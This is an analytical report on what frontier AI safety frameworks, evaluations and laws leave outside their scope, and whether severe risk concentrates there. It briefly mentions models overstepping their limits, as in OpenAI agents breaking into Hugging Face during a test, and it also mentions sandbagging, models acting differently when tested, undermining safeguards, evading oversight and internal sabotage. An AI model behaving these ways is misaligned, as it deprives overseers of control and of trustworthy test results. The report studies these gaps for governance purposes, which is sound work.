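# What AI safety frameworks, evaluations and laws leave out of scope, and whether the worst risks lie there

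## What scope means and how a risk can fall outside it

Companies and governments manage severe risks from advanced AI mainly through safety frameworks that developers publish about their own models, tests that developers and outside bodies run on those models, and laws. The scope of each framework, test or law is the set of models, harms, actors, activities and settings it applies to. Anything outside its scope is an exclusion, whether the drafters left it out on purpose or never thought of it.

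### Frameworks, evaluations and laws

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, is a set of protocols for severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, used alongside the company's other safety practices. The first company piloted a framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The developer names a few dangerous abilities, most often helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold, a level that triggers extra safeguards,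 and promises to test for that level. If a model reaches it, the developer promises to guard the model's parameters against theft, restrict what users can obtain from the model, or hold it back.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people look for inputs that make a model misbehave, or uplift studies, which compare how well people with and without the model do the same task. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, so a framework can be no better than its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. According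 to the report, models also now distinguish tests from real deployment more often.

Laws have come last. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Its rules on models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In the United States, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, which was previously voluntary, but lets them set the thresholds in it.

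These rules apply at different points in a model's life. A company may use a new model for its own coding and research (internal deployment) before, or instead of, offering it to outsiders (external deployment). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal models may have permission to change code or launch training runs. A model may also be altered later. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and a downstream modifier is a person or company that alters a model someone else built. Modification is easiest with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original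 developer has no oversight of what people do with the copies, and estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A company or user can also turn a model into an agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. A test of an agent has to examine those actions, because a test that grades only the final answer will pass an agent that exceeded its permissions along the way but answered correctly.

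### What an exclusion leaves out

A risk can fall outside a framework's scope because of the kind of harm or the kind of actor involved. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate beyond anyone's control. Mass political manipulation is therefore out of scope. In the version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR quotes, the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors", so help to a rich state's weapons programme does not count towards it.

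A rule can also leave out a stage of a model's life. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, enforcement begins only when a company releases a system externally, so it never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself. Other rules leave out a setting of use, as the EU Act does by exempting systems developed and deployed solely for scientific research and development. Rules can also exclude classes of model or developer. US agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, and Srivastava (2026) observes in *R-BED* that a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

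The last kind, a method of testing, is harder to spot because it usually comes from a laboratory's habits and isn't written in a scope clause. A team that tests only a bare language model leaves out everything that can happen once someone connects the model to a payment tool or gives it untrusted documents. Srivastava considers this normal, since evaluations mostly report properties of a model, while the decision to deploy concerns the model together with its tools, permissions, data and safeguards.

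### How exclusions arise

The same omission can happen in different ways, and how it happens affects whether anyone can challenge it. An openly stated exclusion, such as the footnote on generative AI, is the easiest to challenge because any reader can find it.

A threshold puts whatever falls below it out of scope. Under SB 53, for example, only a "large frontier developer" has a duty to publish a framework. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that such classifications invite gaming, since a company can arrange its affairs to qualify for lighter obligations. A vague threshold gives companies even more room to do this. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws both use the word "extensively" as a trigger for internal use without defining it.

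The boundary of scope can also move if a framework has a marginal-risk clause, under which a developer judges a model by the risk it adds to that of models already available. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can increase substantially without any single model crossing the threshold.

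Even when the text clearly covers a model, a company or government official may have the discretion to waive the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scored review of AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that approves the company's accounts of how its models could cause severe harm.

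Finally, some risks go unmentioned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), another scored review, describes a framework that lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, influence operations and discrimination but omits loss of control and automated AI research. The reviewers found no reason for the omission and gave the framework 10% on a criterion that exclusions be "clearly justified and documented". *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison with international risk standards, found that developers also often don't state explicitly how they define risk or why they chose their thresholds.

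Silence is the most awkward case, because an outsider cannot tell whether the drafters considered a risk and dismissed it or never thought of it. Risk analysts met the same difficulty with nuclear reactors, when critics of a major study objected that any list of accidents is incomplete and that the danger lies in the unlisted ones. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, accepted the point and proposed adding an "other" category to every list, then estimating its probability from the available evidence. They also noted that the objection applies to every option, including not building reactors. An AI developer could likewise add an "other" category for the harms its framework does not name and estimate its probability.

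### When an exclusion is a gap

A risk that one document excludes is a gap in the rules only if no other rule covers it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, for example, excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the previous edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. These exclusions would leave a gap only if nobody else took up those subjects, and the report points to other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

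An AI system that a company uses internally can be within the scope of one law and outside the scope of another. The federal bill would not cover a coding agent that a company uses only on its own premises. The California and New York laws explicitly address internal use, and Kwon and Casper think the EU Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

The second rule counts only if it applies to the same model, harm and moment. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, but it doesn't apply to Meta's models. Meta states that its wider governance practices address risks beyond its framework, so whether manipulation is a gap at Meta depends on what those practices and any applicable law require.

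A document can also mention a risk but do little about it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that fewer than half of the federal documents that mention a given risk contain detailed measures for it. Some order an agency to draw up a roadmap but give no assessment criteria. Regulators also cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally, so even a well-drafted duty may go unchecked. A rule that names a risk but requires nothing leaves the risk more or less uncovered, though most real cases are less clear-cut and are better described as partly covered.

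### Tail risk, inherent risk and residual risk

How much a gap matters depends on how bad the harm inside it could be. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying the two, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can then have the same product.

Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, describe a community facing two hazards, each of which costs it an average of 1% of its assets a year. The first strikes every year and destroys 1% of the assets. The second strikes once a century on average and destroys all of them, so its expected annual loss is also 1% (0.01 × 100%). Although the average losses are equal, the community can live with the first hazard indefinitely but may never recover from the second. The second is a tail risk, a low-probability outcome with very large harm.

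Experience is a poor guide to such hazards. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of thirty years without one is about 74% (0.99^30). Mamuji and Etkin examined the hazard plans of all 50 US states and all 13 Canadian provinces and territories, and nine national risk registers. They concluded that many emergency agencies underestimate risk because their methods do not account properly for rare events.

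The same arithmetic limits testing. Srivastava calculates that an evaluator needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and the trials must resemble real use. Other industries at least state a target failure rate. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, so a reader cannot work out from a framework how likely the models it covers are to cause a catastrophe, let alone the models it leaves out.

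Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Srivastava would count only safeguards that someone has shown to work. Suppose that, without safeguards, one in a thousand attempts at misuse would cause serious harm, and that the developer's safeguards stop nine out of ten of those. The residual risk is then one in ten thousand. A fine-tuned copy with the same abilities but no safeguards has the same inherent risk, but its residual risk is one in a thousand, which is ten times higher. A much weaker model might also fall outside the scope and have no safeguards, yet pose very little danger, so some exclusions are sensible.

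### The question in testable form

The central question is whether excluded areas hold more of the severe risk than covered areas. Answering it would require setting a severity threshold and comparing the total residual risk above it in the two. Excluded areas could hold a disproportionate share of the severe risk without holding most of it. For example, if excluded uses made up 10% of all AI use and 30% of the severe risk, covered uses would still hold most of that risk, but the average excluded use would carry almost four times as much of it as the average covered use.

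Nobody has the numbers for this calculation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms are scarce for most risks, and Srivastava advises against quoting any tail figure without a defensible distribution of losses. The nearest model for a test is probably the federal mapping study, which compares what documents cover with expert ratings of vulnerability. Experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable in 17 of 24 categories of risk, while under 30% of the documents that address any risk mention the sector. We would expect this pattern if rules miss the places that need them most, but the ratings are judgements, and a count of mentions is a rough measure of protection.

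The evidence therefore has to be indirect. The texts of frameworks and laws define what is in scope, which we need to know to classify an incident as inside or outside, but they do not measure risk. Reviews that score many companies on the same criteria show which omissions are common. They mostly grade what a company has published, though, and its conduct may be better or worse. Theory gives reasons to expect greater risk outside scope, because attackers may go where safeguards are absent, or inside it, because drafters may have covered the worst dangers first, but it cannot establish how large the difference is.

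Controlled experiments are the best evidence about causes. A researcher can fine-tune a model or give it tools and measure what changes while everything else stays the same, but harmful behaviour in a laboratory is only a proxy for harm in the world. Incident records cover real-world events. If excluded areas are more dangerous, they should account for a larger share of severe incidents than of use. If the worst cases mostly involve powerful released models that the rules already cover, the suspicion is much weaker. But the records are lopsided, because external deployment produces user complaints, outside research and press coverage, whereas internal use, as Kwon and Casper stress, produces no such signals unless the company chooses to disclose them. The records also span only a few years, so they will usually miss a hazard that strikes once a century.

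## What company safety frameworks leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI has two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets the company's own rules for severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, Google's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta's is in its second version.

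Parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are out of date. It sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability, High and Critical, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the update as a future step. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, as *Path to Astra* explains. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published text, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to release.

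| Framework | Harms with a defined threshold | Harms left out or under study | Use inside the company | Altered or openly released models | Effect of rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation have no threshold of their own | In Risk Reports only if misalignment or research risks well exceed those of earlier models | Altered copies appear mainly as a result of theft | Can help justify going ahead, with extra analysis and sometimes board approval |
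| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Persuasion removed; nuclear risk and long-range autonomy under study | Covers significant internal agents that advance the frontier | Versions of a model rated below High ordinarily need no new measures | Can lower safeguards, on three conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; loss of control | Manipulation included but without thresholds | "In some cases", for risks from evading oversight | New report if capabilities change materially | No separate clause |
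| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment | Other risks left to wider company practices | No misuse safeguards required; others apply to high-risk internal use | Open release possible if benefits outweigh risks | One factor in judging risk and security |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Cyberattacks and mass scams; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Gradual or partly remediable harms; nuclear weapons and manipulation not among its domains | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Minor changes inherit the original rating; fine-tuning tests before open release | Comparable models serve as a reference class |

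### Harms that do not qualify

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Tracking means that the company tests for the capability at every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold. The criteria are:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
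3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

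A risk is in scope only if it meets all five criteria. A model that wore down trust in elections over ten years could do enormous damage and still fail the fifth criterion, because there would be time to respond. A new kind of fraud that cost $50 billion would fail the third.

OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on an earlier Meta framework for its criteria, and Meta still uses four very similar ones. Meta doesn't list measurability separately, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate, which has much the same effect. Meta is more open than OpenAI about what the criteria exclude. It concedes that some catastrophic harms will not meet all four, for example because they unfold gradually, and it assigns those to other safety processes.

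Persuasion is the best-known risk that the criteria exclude. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework tracked it, and version 2 dropped it. OpenAI said that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and supports laws and technical standards on the origin of AI content. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not say which one it fails. The fifth is the most likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it.

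The move changes when OpenAI acts. The company can delay a release because of a tracked capability, but usage bans and investigations mostly take effect once people are already using the model.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the everyday problem of persuasion but objects to dropping the extreme case. Version 1 of the framework rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Mowshowitz argues that no society-wide response could cope with such a model, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. The objection seems right for the extreme case, because only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

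OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research categories, for which it studies threats and develops tests but sets no capability thresholds. One reason is that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so the company can't study the subject fully by itself. Another is that anyone building a bomb also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons, and plans to consult the US government on how to assess the danger.

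In version 2, OpenAI split version 1's single autonomy category into three. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category but put long-range autonomy and autonomous replication on the research list because it considered its threat models for them immature. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication is the ability to survive, spread and gain resources. The research list also includes sandbagging, which is when a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, and undermining safeguards.

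OpenAI's framework partly covers the risks on its research list. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. But a model that was exceptionally good at acting alone and unremarkable at biology, hacking and AI research would not cross any threshold.

In 2026 OpenAI partly brought manipulation back into scope with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference. It also sets a much lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release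 may work better than testing beforehand. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, so no test result can put a model over a threshold for manipulation. Nuclear weapons are in a similar position, because the upper two weapons tiers mention only biological and chemical threats.

Google does have a threshold for manipulation, which is also exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google argues against costly security for such models because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is similar to OpenAI's for removing persuasion, but Google uses it to choose a level of protection and keeps the risk in scope.

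Anthropic has the narrowest definition of harm. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In 2025 its weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, which is surprising given how much weight the other three companies put on them. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy, social impacts research and legal compliance documents deal with other matters.

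All four companies include automated AI research in some form, but their thresholds can exclude a good deal. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In the company's example, effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of 3. In a year at double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

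In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress does not meet its threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend may well continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition also affects when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers of its models. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

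### Attackers, thieves and insiders

A framework also depends on whom the company expects to misuse its models. OpenAI's High threshold for weapons concerns help given to a novice with basic technical training, while under Critical the recipient can be an expert developing a new threat. Meta considers state and non-state actors of both high and low skill. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its current framework refers instead to a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic says it is concentrating on teams that would be realistic threats.

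People who might steal a model also matter, because a thief can remove its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves it committed to stopping under its ASL-3 Security Standard, the security half of its AI Safety Level 3 protections. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its version history as a minor revision to a footnote.

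Anthropic had a separate argument for each danger that triggered the standard. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards for everyone, than through theft. Because few employees could steal a model, it thought they made little difference to the risk. For automated research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

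The second argument is sound but limited. The first is weaker, because an employee who stole a model could publish it, giving many people a copy without safeguards. Anthropic offered no figures on whether that is less likely than a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic removed the exclusion from the main text when it rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. The company still plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so the old limit presumably survives as a minimum. Version 3 now covers insiders in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For models that can automate research, it recommends that developers ensure that even malicious employees with maximum access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the controls apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to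 log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

Google treats insiders who might steal a model differently from those who might misuse one. Its 2026 update raised the recommended security for models with dangerous abilities in weapons, cyber or manipulation to a level designed to stop theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For employees who might misuse a model they are allowed to use, Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now.

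That security level largely does not cover theft by governments. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that defenders could use AI too and that society could adapt, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. It recommends higher levels only for models that accelerate or automate AI research. It calls for exceptional security for the most capable of these, and says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

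### Use inside the company and supply to governments

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. If a model reaches the threshold for help with biological weapons, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before outsiders can use the model, but not before its own employees can. This is again because Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with insiders.

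For risks from AI research and misalignment, Google extends the safeguards to "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to automate research or build the company's security systems. In these deployments the model itself may be the danger, which vetting employees does not address. But Google's full capability assessment is due before a model's first external deployment, so a model that the company never releases might not get one, although Google also commits to managing risks throughout development "as appropriate".

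OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers more of what happens inside the company. It applies to significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and it requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. Coverage is less consistent at the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against them. The framework's text confirms this. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber, but only security controls for a model rated High for self-improvement, which might be doing much of the company's research.

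The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, and smaller ones, but less of what happens inside the company. OpenAI applies it to models that it has released to outsiders. It also applies it to internal models "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and only for risks from the evasion of oversight. OpenAI has a legal duty to follow this document because it designated it as its framework under California's SB 53. Its broader commitments on internal use are mainly in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it maintains voluntarily.

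Training and testing are easy to overlook because a model in training has not been deployed. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. That July, its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of one called Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored models use.

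Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if it could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research and Anthropic has determined that those risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research for the company qualifies automatically. An internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons, but no more autonomous than its predecessors, would not qualify. If a model qualifies and Anthropic has not already analysed comparable risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model qualifies. Employees may already be using the model when that period starts.

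Meta regularly assesses catastrophic risk from internal use and gives authorities a summary "as appropriate", but does not promise to publish it. It considers loss of control about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind, but expects cyber, chemical and biological disasters to come mostly from people using released models. If Meta is right, limiting misuse safeguards to external deployment, as Google does, leaves out only a small part of the misuse risk, but weak coverage of misaligned models inside a company would still be unjustified.

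None of the four companies mentions models supplied only to governments in its description of scope, so the answer depends on definitions written for other purposes:

- Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models that are "publicly deployed" and some that are "internally deployed". A model built for a single government agency might be neither. The company does expect that the danger from misaligned AI may eventually extend to systems used within government, and one of its officers reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.
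- OpenAI would have to test a frontier model before supplying it to a government, because the *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. It could then argue that the customer is trustworthy, which the framework accepts as one reason for considering a deployment safe.
- Google counts any release outside the company as external. But it may skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release to a particular organisation, if its internal reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable. Supply to one agency could fit that description.
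- Meta distinguishes limited deployments from closed and open releases and promises a public report only for releases. A government-only model could plausibly be either a limited deployment or a closed release.

OpenAI and Google both allow that a known, vetted customer may pose less risk than the public. That is reasonable for theft or terrorism, but it offers no protection if the danger comes from the government itself.

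### Altered copies and open weights

Companies usually follow a model's release with updates and new versions. They may train a smaller model to imitate the original (distillation), store its numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run (quantisation), or adapt it to particular tasks (fine-tuning). Under a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if the company has determined that a model falls below the High threshold, versions it makes from that model in these three ways will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

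The exemption doesn't cover versions of a model rated High or Critical, and OpenAI also treats a decision to offer fine-tuning to customers or release a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. The rationale for the exemption is that a version of a weak model is probably weak too. There is an exception for versions believed to be more capable, but a company that hasn't tested a version may have no reason to believe that its capability has increased. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

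When version 2 appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. None of the twelve entries in version 2's list mentions it. OpenAI's general explanation for its new approach to testing is that it now releases improved models more often and needs evaluations that can keep pace. That is a reason for faster tests, but it does not explain why the list omits the change.

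Google and Meta also allow an earlier version's assessment to cover a later one. Google treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It repeats the full assessment only if a version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier conclusion that its risks were acceptable. Meta presumes that minor modifications, including light fine-tuning and added tools, leave a model's risk rating unchanged, but it requires the new version to have safeguards at least equivalent to the old one's. This requirement makes Meta's rule stricter than OpenAI's for dangerous models.

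Open release is a harder problem because the company gives up control of every copy. Google acknowledges that anyone with a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards, but it still allows open release of a model that has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Before deploying such a model, Google must normally conclude that safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level and that the weights are secure enough. It can meet the security requirement by reaching the recommended security level, showing that its security is otherwise adequate, or judging that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

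The clause therefore removes only the security requirement. The requirement for safeguards remains, and it ought to be very hard to meet for open weights, because Google expects that people will be able to remove the safeguards. But Google gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks and does not commit to publishing the calculation. The same clause applies to its thresholds for AI research, including the one for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

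Meta is the most specific about how to test open models. Before an open release, it assumes that adversaries will retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most they could achieve. It also updates its published report if it later releases a closed model openly. OpenAI also includes fine-tuning in its tests when it plans to release weights. Anthropic discusses modified models mainly in connection with theft.

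All of these duties fall on the original developer. None of these frameworks can bind someone who downloads a model and retrains it. The developer can prevent harm from retrained copies only before release, so the quality of its fine-tuning tests matters far more for an open model than for a closed one.

### Allowances for rivals' models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a marginal-risk clause that lets them consider what other developers have released. All three argue that one company's restraint achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but they set very different conditions for using the clause.

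OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

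Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40%. The third condition would let OpenAI lower its rate to just above 40%, and would require it to improve again if the rival did. The first condition is the main restraint, because it is met only if most of the people OpenAI would otherwise have blocked could use the rival's model instead. That is unlikely if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain.

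The same document also has a looser route. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging that judgement publicly.

Anthropic added its clause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now describes a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

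The clause applies when Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it too. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise in this clause to remain safer than the competitor it compares itself with. It makes a similar promise elsewhere, but only for models that can automate research, and only if it has strong evidence that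 all relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk.

Google sets the fewest conditions. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether another publicly available model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. It can also accept lower security for a model's weights if similar models are no better protected. Google does not have to announce when it relies on either argument, obtain special approval or stay ahead of the rival. It reasons that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It does not list rivals' safeguards as a factor in judging deployments that pose research or misalignment risks, perhaps because a misaligned model inside Google would be no less dangerous if another company had one too.

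The marginal-risk clauses fit poorly with the way these companies define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI measures help with weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google compares misuse risks with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, they avoid the problem Ziosi and colleagues identified, in which each release raises the standard for the next. The clauses bring back a moving baseline when the company decides what to do about a model it has already found dangerous. A model could count as a serious weapons risk compared with the tools of 2021 and still be released with reduced safeguards because a competitor had released something similar the month before.

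## What AI safety laws exempt

Company frameworks contain little about governments as customers, and they cannot bind people who download a model and retrain it. Laws could cover both groups, but lawmakers have exempted several of the same areas, including military use, research, many open models, smaller developers and most people who modify a model. Lawmakers usually gave a reason, and in some cases another body of law applies instead.

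### Military, defence and national security

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption, like the Act's others, dates from the original 2024 text. The 2026 amendments mostly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and eased the burden on smaller companies.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. A company that sells image-recognition software only to an army is exempt. If it also sells the software to the police, it must comply with the Act, because law enforcement is not an exempt purpose. An army that buys an ordinary commercial product and uses it to pick targets is exempt for that use.

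The exemption refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that offers a model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army is one of the customers. It is less clear whether a developer has those duties for a model that it builds for, and offers to, only one defence ministry.

The main reason for the exemption is that EU legislators had little power to regulate national security, which is the sole responsibility of each member state under the Treaty on European Union. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force and other military activities.

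International law applies, but it is only a partial substitute for AI safety laws. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. Neither treaty requires a developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft or report an accident. Intelligence agencies are subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but oversight is much stricter in some countries than in others.

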